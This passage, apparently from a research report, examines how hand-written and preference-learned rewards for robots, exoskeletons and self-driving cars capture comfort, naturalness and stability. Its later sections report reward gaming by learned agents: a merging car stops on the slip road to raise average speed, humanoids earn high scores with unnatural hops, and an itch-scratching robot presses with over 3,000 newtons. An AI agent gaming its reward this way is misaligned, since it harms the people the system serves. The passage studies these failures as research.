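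| Metric | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Feet sinking into the floor | 53.6% |
| Absolute joint error against a recorded example | 62.7% |
| Jerk | 65.5% |
| Contact between body and ground | 71.8% |
| MotionCritic, a network trained on people's choices | 85.1% |

Each hand-written rule provides some information, but a rule about feet cannot detect an arm that bends the wrong way. Comparison with a recorded example has a different weakness, because the example shows only one of many natural ways to perform an action. MotionCritic had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same annotators and the same generator. It still agreed with 81.4% of choices made by another annotator about motions from another generator.

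The FID cannot compare two single motions, so the researchers tested it on groups. They sorted 1,190 recorded human motions into five groups by MotionCritic's score and asked five new people to compare motions from different groups. The people's preferences followed MotionCritic's order, but the FID's ranking of the groups did not. Some motions in the lowest-scoring group contained recording faults, which is another reason not to treat every recording as natural.

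When ten annotators answered the same 312 questions, all ten gave the same answer to 82% of them. If that holds in general, people differ less about naturalness than about comfort, and one function could serve nearly all observers. But the procedure probably inflated the agreement. The researchers told annotators which faults to look for, made them pass a test, and sent back any batch that matched an expert's answers too rarely. Many of the generated motions also had obvious faults, such as jitter or twisted limbs. Untrained people choosing between two competent gaits might disagree much more.

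A movement can also look natural without being physically possible. *PP-Motion* (2025) describes a large gap between the movements people consider feasible and those that obey physics. An animator can ignore this gap, but a robot cannot perform a movement that would make it fall over.

Training a motion generator on people's preferences can also worsen qualities they were not asked to judge. When the MotionCritic researchers used their network to adjust a motion generator, new raters increasingly preferred the results as training went on, but the generator's accuracy at producing the requested action fell from 98% at the start to 88% at step 800. Accuracy was still 98% at step 600, so stopping then would have avoided the loss. Researchers still combine several kinds of evidence for such reasons. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026), for example, reports jerk and foot sliding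 together with comparisons by a vision-language model and ratings by people.

### A drone judged by the person who wrote its reward

Most of those comparisons concern animated figures, not robots trained by reinforcement learning. *MAPL* (2026) describes learning from preferences as relatively unexplored for walking robots, because a walk has to meet several objectives at once. The most detailed comparison between a hand-written reward and a person's choices comes from *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), in which a small quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, learned to fly continuous vertical loops called powerloops.

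Their hand-written reward has three terms:

r = 0.5 × (speed along the circle) − 3 × (distance from the plane of the circle) − (penalty for rapid changes in the commands)

The speed term counts only up to a maximum. The distance term keeps the loop from drifting sideways. At these weights, drifting 10 cm out of the plane cancels the reward for 0.6 m/s of speed along the circle. The last term penalises the size of the fast-changing part of each command, which the software separates from the slow-changing part. Its weights are small, at 0.008 for rotation commands and 0.0001 for thrust.

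Merk and colleagues then trained a drone without this reward, using a person's choices from pairs of 1.25-second clips from the simulator. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs and discarded those they could not judge, which left 1,000 labels. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The researchers then checked which clip in each pair would have scored higher under the hand-written reward.

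| | Annotator chose clip 1 | Annotator chose clip 2 | Annotator called it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward preferred clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward preferred clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding the 76 ties, the reward matched the annotator's choice in 323 + 238 = 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The margin of error is about three percentage points if the pairs are independent, so the reward did capture something that the annotator valued. It didn't capture much, though, since always picking clip 1 would have matched the annotator's choice in 519 pairs, or 56.2%.

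The annotator had also designed the reward. Merk and colleagues argue that this strengthens their case, since the disagreement cannot come from a misunderstanding of the task. They attribute the disagreement to a fundamental limitation of writing rewards by hand: people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and these are hard to express as Markov terms.

The experiment is good evidence that knowing what you want does not guarantee that you can write it down. The stronger conclusion needs more support, because the experiment tested only one reward, with three terms. Nobody refitted the three weights to the 1,000 labels or added a term for timing. Either change might have raised the agreement well above 60.7%, and the reward would still have been environmental.

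The way the software selected pairs may also have lowered the figure. It chose some of them (a third or a half; the paper states both) because several reward models, all trained on the annotator's earlier labels, made conflicting predictions about which clip was better. Such pairs are likely to be close calls, on which any two judges would agree less often than on random pairs.

The researchers also didn't measure how consistent the annotator was, which they could have done by showing some pairs twice. Suppose the annotator has a settled preference about each pair, but reports it correctly only 70% of the time because the clips are so alike. The annotator would then give the same answer twice on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of repeated pairs. To agree with 60.7% of such labels, the reward would have to match the settled preferences on 77% of pairs. If the annotator were right 90% of the time, they would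 repeat their answer on 82% of pairs, and the reward would match only 63% of the settled preferences. Without repeated pairs, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the reward and how much from the annotator.

The study also lacks independent annotators, as Merk and colleagues acknowledge. One person's labels aren't enough to tell whether the reward disagrees with people in general or just with this person's taste. The camera angle may also matter, because someone who sees the loop from the side can hardly tell whether the drone is drifting towards or away from them, and the reward penalises that drift. The researchers note that judgements depend on the viewpoint and that annotators cannot see quantities such as energy use. Some of the disagreement might therefore concern things that the designer cared about but could not see in the clips.

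The paper's best-known performance figures measure how well a method recovers a known reward formula from comparisons between clips, not whether people liked the flying. Merk and colleagues' method trains five reward models together and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. It reached 88.4% of the score of a drone trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard method of learning from preferences. The labels in this test were synthetic, meaning that a computer chose the clip with the higher hand-written reward, and the same reward then scored the results.

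| Training method | Average best score over three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| New method, synthetic labels | 382.4 | 80.8 |
| Standard preference method, synthetic labels | 238.9 | 157.5 |

The results also varied widely between runs. The new method beat the standard one by 143.5 points, less than the spread in the standard method's results, so three runs are too few to tell how large the improvement is.

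Policies trained on the hand-written reward, on synthetic labels and on the annotator's labels all flew powerloops with a real 220-gram drone. The researchers also taught it a vertical figure of eight using only a person's choices and no hand-written reward, so preferences are a practical way to specify a new manoeuvre. Merk and colleagues do not report whether observers preferred the loops learned from the annotator's labels to those learned from the hand-written reward. They could find out by showing both kinds of loop to people who had not written the reward, from several angles and without saying which was which.

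## Measured stability and perceived stability

Unlike comfort and naturalness, stability has a physical definition that doesn't depend on anyone's experience. A computer can calculate from a body's position and speed whether it can stop without taking a step. But people also want a machine to feel or look steady, and experiments on balance have found that how steady people feel can change a great deal while the physical measures hardly change.

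### The margin of stability

Whether someone who is tipping forwards can stop depends on their speed as well as their position. Hof and colleagues combined the two in 2005 in a measure called the margin of stability, which *Effects of experimentally induced cervical spine mobility alteration on the postural organisation* applies to people starting to walk. Let x be the forward position of the person's centre of mass, v its forward speed, and b the position of the front edge of the foot. Then

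margin = b − (x + v/ω₀), where ω₀ = √(g/l)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s², and l is roughly the length of the leg.

The formula treats the body as an inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on top of a stiff leg. By pressing with the toes or the heel, the person can move the point u where the ground pushes back on the foot. The body's acceleration is ω₀²(x − u), so pressing further forward slows a forward movement. If X stands for x + v/ω₀, then X changes at the rate

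v + ω₀(x − u) = ω₀(X − u)

While X is behind the front edge of the foot, the person can press down ahead of X, which makes this rate negative and brings X back. Once X has passed the edge, no point under the foot is ahead of it, so X keeps moving forwards until the person takes a step or grabs something.

For a leg length of 0.9 m, ω₀ is 3.30 per second. Suppose the centre of mass is 10 cm behind the front edge.

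| Forward speed | v/ω₀ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 7.6 cm | +2.4 cm |
| 0.40 m/s | 12.1 cm | −2.1 cm |

The slower person can stop on the spot, but the faster one needs a step. The dividing line is 0.33 m/s.

A robot normally records its position, its speed and where its feet are, so a designer can use the margin as a Markov environmental reward. But a larger margin isn't always better. According to *Cortical midfrontal theta dynamics following foot strike may index response adaptation*, increasing the margin beyond some value no longer matters for stability. When people walk normally, they also let X pass the front of the supporting foot, then catch themselves with the next step. A robot rewarded for a large forward margin at every moment would therefore shuffle or stand still. *Walking with noise* interprets changes in the margin as changes in how people control their gait, because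 the margin depends on their walking strategy.

### Standing at the edge of a platform

A person wearing or riding a machine senses its steadiness through their inner ear, muscles, joints and eyes. An onlooker has only their eyes, but can see the whole machine. The two can disagree about how steady it is, for example if the wearer or rider feels a jolt too small to see.

Balance researchers have studied how steady people feel by making them nervous. In *Consciously processing balance leads to distorted perceptions of instability in older adults*, Ellmers, Kal and Young (2020) asked 26 people over 60 to stand still for a minute with their feet 10 cm apart. They stood once on the ground and twice, without a harness, at the edge of a platform 0.6 m high. In one platform trial they also recited the months of the year, which left them less attention for their balance. After each trial, they rated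 how stable they had felt, from 0 to 100%.

| | Ground | Platform | Platform, reciting months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt stability | 90.6% | 70.2% | 78.1% |
| Size of sway | 5.2 mm | 4.8 mm | 4.4 mm |
| Frequency of sway | 0.26 Hz | 0.35 Hz | 0.43 Hz |

People felt much less stable on the platform, although the size of their sway did not change significantly. Their sway became faster, and they might have noticed that. But when they recited the months, their sway became even faster and they felt steadier, so faster sway can't fully explain why they felt less stable on the platform.

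Ellmers and colleagues also compared people on the platform with one another, adding 18 participants from an earlier study. The size of a person's sway accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how stable they felt. Including fear of falling and how much people had thought about their balance raised this to 34%, but only thinking about balance made a clear independent contribution.

This is good evidence that a measure of sway can miss a change in felt stability, but it has limits. The ground trial always came last, so practice may explain part of the difference between ground and platform. It can't explain the difference between the two platform trials, because the researchers varied their order. Everyone was also standing still and swaying by a few millimetres. Someone about to fall would presumably notice, so a wider range of movement would probably produce a stronger link between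 sway and feeling. The researchers measured sway rather than Hof's margin, which also depends on how far people lean. According to *Postural threat increases sample entropy of postural control*, healthy young adults typically lean away from a drop, so their margin on the dangerous side may grow while they feel less safe.

Other experiments mostly agree. *Effects of height-induced postural threat on static and dynamic balance performance* pools many studies and finds that height reduces the size of sway by 0.20 standard deviations and raises its frequency by 1.06. *Emotional state as a modulator of autonomic and somatic nervous system activity* describes an experiment by Cleworth and colleagues in which people at a height swayed less but perceived about as much sway as before. Cleworth and colleagues suggest that the senses become more sensitive under threat. But in *Effects of restricted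 compared to free arms motion during standing and walking*, adolescents at a height both felt less stable and swayed more from side to side.

A designer could predict some of this by recording the platform's height, which is easy to measure, as well as the body's movement. A formula that included height could predict that people feel less steady near a drop, but it would not predict who feels unsteady. All the participants stood on the same platform, yet their ratings had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, compared with 11 on the ground.

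### Which gaits exoskeleton wearers prefer

Some powered exoskeletons, which are wearable robots, can walk for people whose legs are paralysed. One is Atalante, made by the French company Wandercraft. In several experiments, researchers asked people which of its gaits they preferred, but did not ask them directly how stable they felt.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, had three able-bodied people walk in an exoskeleton with step lengths from 8 to 18 cm. Each person walked 20 times, compared each walk with the one before, and could ask for longer or shorter steps. An algorithm called CoSpar used up to 19 comparisons and these requests to estimate how much the person liked each step length and to choose what to try next. Each wearer then ranked three gaits that the algorithm had rated highest, average and lowest, without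 knowing which was which. All three wearers' rankings matched the algorithm's. Random rankings would all match about once in 216 attempts, though the gaits were chosen to be far apart in the algorithm's ratings. The researchers also measured the wearers' energy use, but it did not indicate their preferences because the exoskeleton does the walking.

In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the method to six features of the gait, including step length, step width and the tilt of the pelvis. Six able-bodied people with no experience of exoskeletons each made up to 29 comparisons over 30 walks. Each then compared the gait the new algorithm, LineCoSpar, picked for them with four random ones. They preferred the algorithm's choice in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but one person preferred it in only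 one of four.

The researchers then tested whether physical formulas could explain these choices. Their "static" formula penalises the squared distance between the wearer's centre of mass and the point where the ground pushes back, so it favours gaits that keep the body over the supporting foot. Their "dynamic" formula penalises the squared distance between the swinging foot and its next landing place. They say this promotes dynamic stability. In a dynamically stable gait, the supporting force reaches the edge of the foot for part of each step.

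| Wearer | Preferred step length | Choices predicted by static formula | Choices predicted by dynamic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 cm | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 13.6 cm | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 13.7 cm | 37.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.7 cm | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 16.1 cm | 100% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 17.7 cm | 75% | 37.5% |

Tucker and colleagues conclude that the dynamic formula captures the preferences of everyone except wearer 5. Their figures don't quite support this, because the dynamic formula did no better than guessing for wearer 3 and worse than guessing for wearer 6. Averaged over the six wearers, the static formula predicted 65% of choices and the dynamic one 62.5%. Using whichever formula suited each wearer would raise this to 83%, but that overstates the accuracy because the formula is picked after seeing the answers. With so few comparisons per wearer, the exact percentages mean little. The contrast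 between wearers 1 and 5 is more convincing, since what one liked in a gait was close to what the other disliked.

These formulas measure kinds of stability, but the wearers chose gaits for comfort. A wearer might prefer longer steps because they felt steadier or because they were less tedious.

*ROIAL* (2020) comes closer to asking about safety. Three able-bodied people each rated 40 Atalante gaits on a four-grade scale, and could also compare each gait with the previous one. The lowest grade was for gaits that felt so "unsafe or uncomfortable" that the wearer never wanted to repeat them, so the ratings can't separate fear from discomfort. After 30 gaits, the algorithm predicted the grades of ten new ones, and most predictions were within one grade of the wearer's answer. This is an easy test, because always predicting the third grade would be within one grade of every answer except the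 lowest. All three wearers disliked gaits with the least pelvic tilt, both sideways and forwards, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The researchers report that the ratings were very noisy and may have depended on the order of the gaits.

Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, studied a smaller device that adds torque at both ankles while the wearer does the walking. They let people find their preferred settings and examined how repeatable the choices were and how they varied with walking speed and experience of the device. The study had 24 participants, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings* (2022). Engineers commonly use height and weight to tune such devices, but neither affected the preferred settings, according to University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons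 with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). The researchers left it to later work to explain why people prefer certain settings and how those preferences relate to energy use and muscle activity.

### Getting used to the machine

A wearer's opinion can also change while the machine stays the same. *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025) is a pilot study of a robot that guides people's legs as they walk. Participants tried several gait patterns, including one personalised for them, and showed no significant differences in which they preferred or found most comfortable or natural. But they found their third trial more comfortable and natural than their first, regardless of the pattern. They were also confident in their rankings, with an average confidence of 8.3 out of 10 for which pattern was most comfortable. A small pilot could easily miss a real difference between patterns,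 so the study doesn't prove that personalisation is useless.

Growing familiarity is a problem for any method that compares each gait with the previous one. If every walk feels a little better than the last because the wearer is getting used to the device, the improvement will look like a result of whatever the algorithm changed. Repeating an early gait near the end would show how much of the improvement is due to practice.

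People may not know exactly how they are walking, either. *Projecting the New Body* (2025) followed nine people learning to walk with a robotic leg. They repeatedly chose, from three viewing angles, the representation that best matched how they believed they walked, and named the gait features they had relied on. The researchers compared the choices with measurements of those features. Even the best features, such as the symmetry of step times, accounted for more than half of the variation in only 12 of 27 cases (nine people at three angles). This concerns body image, not stability, but a wearer who misjudges their steps may well misjudge their balance.

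### A humanoid that people preferred to a faster one

The experiment most relevant to how onlookers perceive stability is in *Eureka* (2023), which introduced a system of the same name that uses a language model to write and revise reward code. The system normally gives the language model automatic measurements of the result, but in this experiment a person described in plain words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's run.

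The first reward function encouraged forward speed and penalised energy use and falling, which produced a series of squat jumps. After the person asked for running, the language model added a reward meant to make the legs alternate and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The humanoid then waddled with its torso low. The next version penalised a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot. The model then added penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation but dropped the penalty for a low torso, so the person had to ask for it again.

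The code makes the hopping less surprising. The term for alternating legs rewarded the absolute difference between two joint positions. An agent can keep that difference large by holding one joint bent and the other straight, without alternating them.

The researchers showed 20 students who were not involved in the research videos of two humanoids: the final one, shaped by the comments, and one that Eureka had trained for speed alone. According to the later version, *Eureka* (2024), 15 preferred the humanoid shaped by the comments, although it was 26% slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 against 7.53. If the students had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

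The researchers describe this as trading speed for stability and say that the new gait was safer and more stable, "as instructed by the human". But they asked the students which video they preferred, not which humanoid looked steadier. In the published comments, the person asks for upright running and objects to jumping, waddling and hopping, but never mentions stability or safety. The students may have preferred the gait because it looked more human. They also compared only one video of each humanoid, so the effects of posture, speed and steadiness on their votes can't be separated.

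The experiment is stronger evidence about who has to write the reward. The final version was an ordinary environmental reward, and human judgement was necessary only while the language model was revising the code. A formula could therefore capture at least part of what these onlookers wanted, but finding one took several rounds of watching the humanoid.

Newer work on how robots look doesn't fill the gap. In *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies* (2025), 49 people watched 18 videos of a four-legged robot with different ways of controlling its spine, but they judged which looked most natural. Their answers depended on the gait, with one strategy ranked fourth overall but first when the robot trotted.

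### Rewarding the margin and ignoring the feeling

A safety-minded designer might reply that the reward should use the measured margin and leave the wearer to get used to the machine, because falls injure people and feeling unsteady doesn't. The balance experiments give this some support, since reciting the months made people feel steadier without significantly reducing the size of their sway. An exoskeleton rewarded only for felt stability could therefore raise its score by talking to its wearer, without becoming any safer.

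But the exoskeleton has to balance the wearer's body too, and fear changes how people move. At a height, people typically stiffen their muscles and make smaller, faster corrections. *Postural threat increases sample entropy of postural control* describes how people lean further forward and sway more when they expect the floor to move. Suppose the person in the earlier example, moving at 0.25 m/s with a margin of 2.4 cm, is wearing an exoskeleton and leans 3 cm further forward because they expect a jolt. The margin falls to −0.6 cm, and they need an extra step that they wouldn't have needed if they were relaxed.

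People can restrict their sway out of fear even when they aren't in real danger. *Fear of heights shapes postural responses to vibration-induced balance perturbation* compared people with high and low fear of heights while vibration disturbed their balance. The fearful group restricted their sway more even at ground level, where the groups differed more than at a height. A wearer who distrusts an exoskeleton might similarly brace against it on a flat floor.

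It is uncertain whether bracing makes a fall more likely. Researchers say the stiffening may protect someone who is standing still. It might help less when an exoskeleton is moving the wearer's legs, but these experiments did not involve exoskeletons, so the effect of distrust on a wearer's stability margin has yet to be measured.

A designer can account for both measured and perceived stability. The Atalante experiments started with a library of gaits that engineers had already calculated to be dynamically stable, and used wearers' preferences only to choose among them. Gaits had to be physically stable but weren't rewarded for extra stability. Treating stability as a requirement makes sense because extra margin eventually stops being useful. It also prevents a nervous wearer from choosing a gait that feels steady but would tip them over.

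The stability requirement still has to hold with a person in the exoskeleton. If the designer checks it in a simulator with a relaxed dummy, the calculation leaves out how the wearer leans and stiffens. Atalante has force sensors under its feet, so engineers could check the balance of each gait with a real wearer, including one who doesn't trust the exoskeleton yet.

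## How a missing or misweighted criterion produces worse behaviour

A criterion is hard to specify if the designer can recognise behaviour that meets it but cannot write a rule that ranks behaviours as they would. The designer of the acrobatic drone's reward had this difficulty.

An agent can maximise its reward and still behave badly if the designer makes any of three mistakes. The reward may leave out something that matters, such as comfort in a reward for punctuality alone. It may use a poor proxy, such as jerk for a passenger who only minds hard braking. Or it may include the right quantities but trade them off at the wrong rate.

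### Choosing a weight for the stopping car

Braking evenly from speed v at deceleration a takes v/a seconds and v²/2a metres. A car that kept its speed would cover the same distance in half the time, so the stop costs v/(2a) seconds. Suppose the discomfort of the stop is as bad for the passenger as a delay of w·a² seconds. (This counts each stop once and uses no discount, so the numbers differ from the earlier example.) The agent then minimises

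cost = v/(2a) + w·a²

Harder braking saves time but adds discomfort. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −v/(2a²) + 2wa, equals zero, which gives

a = (v/4w)^(1/3)

For a car travelling at 15 m/s, the best braking depends on w as follows.

| Weight w | Best deceleration | Time lost | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 m/s² | 3.2 s | 48 m |
| 0.1 | 3.3 m/s² | 2.2 s | 34 m |
| 0.01 | 7.2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 16 m |
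| 0 | As hard as the car can brake | Least possible | Least possible |

Leaving out the comfort term is the same as setting its weight, w, to zero. Smaller errors do less damage because braking varies with the inverse cube root of w, so doubling w reduces braking by only 21%. Suppose the passenger's true weight is 0.1, and the best possible stop carries a total penalty equivalent to 3.4 seconds. The penalty is 3.8 seconds for a car trained with a weight of 0.3 and 6.2 seconds for one trained with 0.01. For a car trained without the term, it is 10.8 seconds if the tyres allow 10 m/s².

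The car can measure its deceleration and the time it loses, but it can't measure w, which depends on how many seconds a passenger would give up for a gentler stop. The passenger could reveal w by choosing a stop. Rearranging the formula gives w = v/(4a³), so someone who prefers to brake at 2.3 m/s² from 15 m/s has a weight of about 0.3.

That only works if the square of the deceleration is the right proxy. Suppose this passenger also minds how long the braking lasts, so that their discomfort is proportional to a² multiplied by the duration v/a. The speed then cancels out of the calculation, and they want 2.3 m/s² from any speed. A car with w = 0.3 would give them the right stop from 15 m/s but brake at 2.9 m/s² from 30 m/s, which is 26% too hard. A designer who tested the car only in town would notice nothing wrong, and no single weight is right at both speeds. (Some preferences defeat every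 weighted sum, like the compromise ride described earlier, but here a better proxy would be enough.)

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind. In other situations, the agent considers other objectives that would explain the same reward and plans cautiously. On a motorway, the car would treat both 2.3 and 2.9 m/s² as possibly right, but its list of alternative objectives would still have to include the passenger's real one.

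### What happens to attributes the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that a missing term can do unlimited harm under some conditions. In the paper's model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot maximizes an objective that rises with some of these attributes and leaves out the others.

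If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and score higher.

The minimum might be tolerable, so this doesn't yet imply a disaster. The main theorem adds the condition that, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or leaves utility below that level. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so without the condition this harm isn't guaranteed.

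The stopping car fits the model, with punctuality and comfort as the two attributes. Raising the deceleration from 3 to 4 m/s² saves 0.6 seconds, while raising it from 9 to 10 m/s² saves less than 0.1 seconds and adds far more discomfort. A car rewarded only for saving time will still brake harder for that small gain. Its tyres limit how hard it can brake, and therefore how much discomfort it can cause. A train that cannot brake harder than 1.5 m/s² would cause much less discomfort with the same incomplete reward.

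The theorem fails to apply in several situations that matter in practice:

- The person may be willing to trade comfort for speed at a constant rate, and the world may allow trades at exactly that rate. Omitting comfort then costs nothing.
- The attributes may not compete. An energy penalty made a four-legged robot trot, although nobody rewarded trotting.
- The robot may be unable to change the omitted attributes. Firm limits on acceleration and jerk come close to this, but the designer has to know which quantities to limit.
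- The person may revise the objective as the robot works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can keep gaining if they always reward the attributes that matter most at that moment and update the objective before the robot has made large changes, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. If the robot might sacrifice a lot of comfort for a tiny gain in speed, the person has no such guarantee, and the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

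Agents don't usually push their objective to the limit. In the paper's example of a content recommender, utility rises at first and falls only later, so an incomplete reward can look fine during a short test.

### Auditing rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues checked how well published rewards matched what people want from a car. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors, since only one of the ten fully described its learning problem. They then applied eight checks, most of which don't require training an agent.

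"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Both returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions it examines, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. This mistake is easy to make. If a reward function gives 1 point for each kilometre and subtracts 3 for a crash, a car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip earns 2 points, while a parked car earns 0.

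A reward can pass this check and still tolerate far too much risk. Suppose staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 10 and crashing earns −90. Driving then has the same expected return as parking when one trip in ten ends in a crash, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine rewards. None of them required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

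One defence of small crash penalties is that a large one can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves, so that the final reward still reflects the acceptable risk. They found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving agents learned, perhaps because designers had noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward. So a reward that ranks a crash above parking can still produce a car that mostly avoids crashing. But nearly everyone agrees that crashing is worse than parking, and designers are unlikely to forget to penalise it. If they often misjudge that penalty, they have little reason to trust their first guess at a penalty for discomfort.

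Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded how the car drove as well as the results it achieved. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another gave the car more reward for keeping to the centre of the track, and its designers reported that the car failed to take the best line as a result.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an intermediate step can be too much. In its example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then wait a long time before it can earn more. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1,000 but the agent can reach it only once in about 1,000 steps, an average of 1 per step. If the intermediate state gives just 50 per step, the agent earns the most by staying there forever. A comfort bonus for every second of smooth driving has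 the same weakness, because a taxi could earn more reward by making the ride longer.

### What experts did with an hour and a small grid

Booth and colleagues observed experts making mistakes as they wrote rewards. The 30 experts included 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for the agent that had to keep itself fed, and could earn a bonus if the agent did well.

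Many of the rewards worked only in easy layouts. The best policy was the right one under 83% of the experts' rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 10% at each step and cannot eat while thirsty, so it has a 73% chance of arriving ready to eat after a 3-step journey but only 39% after a 9-step one. A reward that gives half a point per step for waiting at the water can make the short journey worthwhile but not the long one. An expert who saw only a short journey would have missed the problem.

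Experts also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. One expert had tried a reward that kept the agent fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 training episodes, but submitted one that kept it fed for only 1,031 with the same algorithm.

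In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with different discount factors. The correlation between the rewards' rankings at discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A reward that works well in one training setup may therefore work badly in another.

The study covered one small task, included inexperienced as well as experienced designers, and gave them only an hour. But the task was unusually easy to specify. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have captured it exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from that reward. Even so, 97% of the experts added other terms. Comfort is harder to specify because it has no exact score.

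### When better optimisation makes things worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether better agents compensate for a flawed reward, using simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, an Atari game and insulin treatment. They wrote nine flawed rewards, paired each with a "true" reward, and trained neural networks of very different sizes on the flawed ones.

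In five of the nine cases, the larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those, behaviour changed abruptly once the network was large enough. One agent, for example, controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, although the intended goal was to reduce their travel time. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. If ten cars travelling at 20 m/s slow down so that an eleventh can join and all of them travel at 18 m/s, the average speed is 18 m/s. If the eleventh car stops instead and the others stay at 20 m/s, the average is 18.2 m/s, even though that car never reaches its destination.

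| Error in the reward | Cases | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 4 | 1 |
| Different measure, or an omitted cost | 4 | 3 |
| Measuring only part of the road | 1 | 1 |

The researchers picked these cases, so the proportions don't show how often each error causes harm in general. They are consistent with the braking calculation, though, in which a moderately wrong weight does less damage than a missing term. One of the harmless errors was too small a penalty on acceleration in traffic. In the Atari game, too small a penalty on jerky movement did no harm as networks grew. With longer training, the misweighted reward and the true reward rose together at first, but the true reward eventually fell.

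In most cases, the flawed reward and the true reward were positively correlated, even for the trained agents. This matters for comfort formulas. Peak acceleration may predict discomfort well on ordinary rides, but an agent looks for unusual rides on which the formula gives a high score, and the passenger may dislike those. (Agents exploit rewards learned from human judgements in the same way.)

These networks are small by current standards, but newer experiments have found similar problems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested policies trained on rewards written by language models, and scored them with the benchmarks' hand-written rewards. Of 67 policies for a humanoid that had to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. In another benchmark, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on its task but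 at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg.

Only two people rated the behaviour, and both had worked on the paper. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed its task (0.83). Even so, 70 of 73 ratings gave the humanoids the lowest possible score for naturalness. The researchers hypothesise that as automated reward design improves, it will widen the gap between scores and natural movement unless designers include naturalness in the objective or the feedback, but they haven't tested this.

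### Telling poor learning from a wrong reward

An odd gait might come from the learning algorithm instead of the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests this with two hand-written policies that involve no learning. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained humanoids. The benchmark therefore gives high reward to strange movement regardless of how an agent finds it.

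A humanoid may move strangely because the reward favours strange movement or because it has not finished learning. Suppose it hops and earns 75% of the reward. If a natural walk would earn 95%, better training might still make it walk, but if a natural walk would earn only 70%, better training would make the problem worse. Scoring a recording of a natural walk, adapted to the robot, would show which is the case.

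In a very small environment, a computer can find the best policy almost exactly, so a reward can be judged separately from the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues did this to establish that 53% of their experts' rewards were wrong. They also found a reward that had the right best policy, at least in the easy layouts, but kept the agent fed for 232,055 steps with one algorithm and only 107 with another. The gap was smaller but still large when they repeated the test with 30 runs. Changing how that reward defined the task would have been the wrong fix.

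For a real car, nobody can calculate the best policy, but the designer can watch the return during training. If the return is still low and the ride is rough, the agent may need more training. If the return keeps rising while passengers like the ride less, the reward is wrong. Readers of research papers often can't make this comparison. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in eight of the driving papers they studied in detail, and only three of those eight reported the return.

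### What tuning can fix and what it costs

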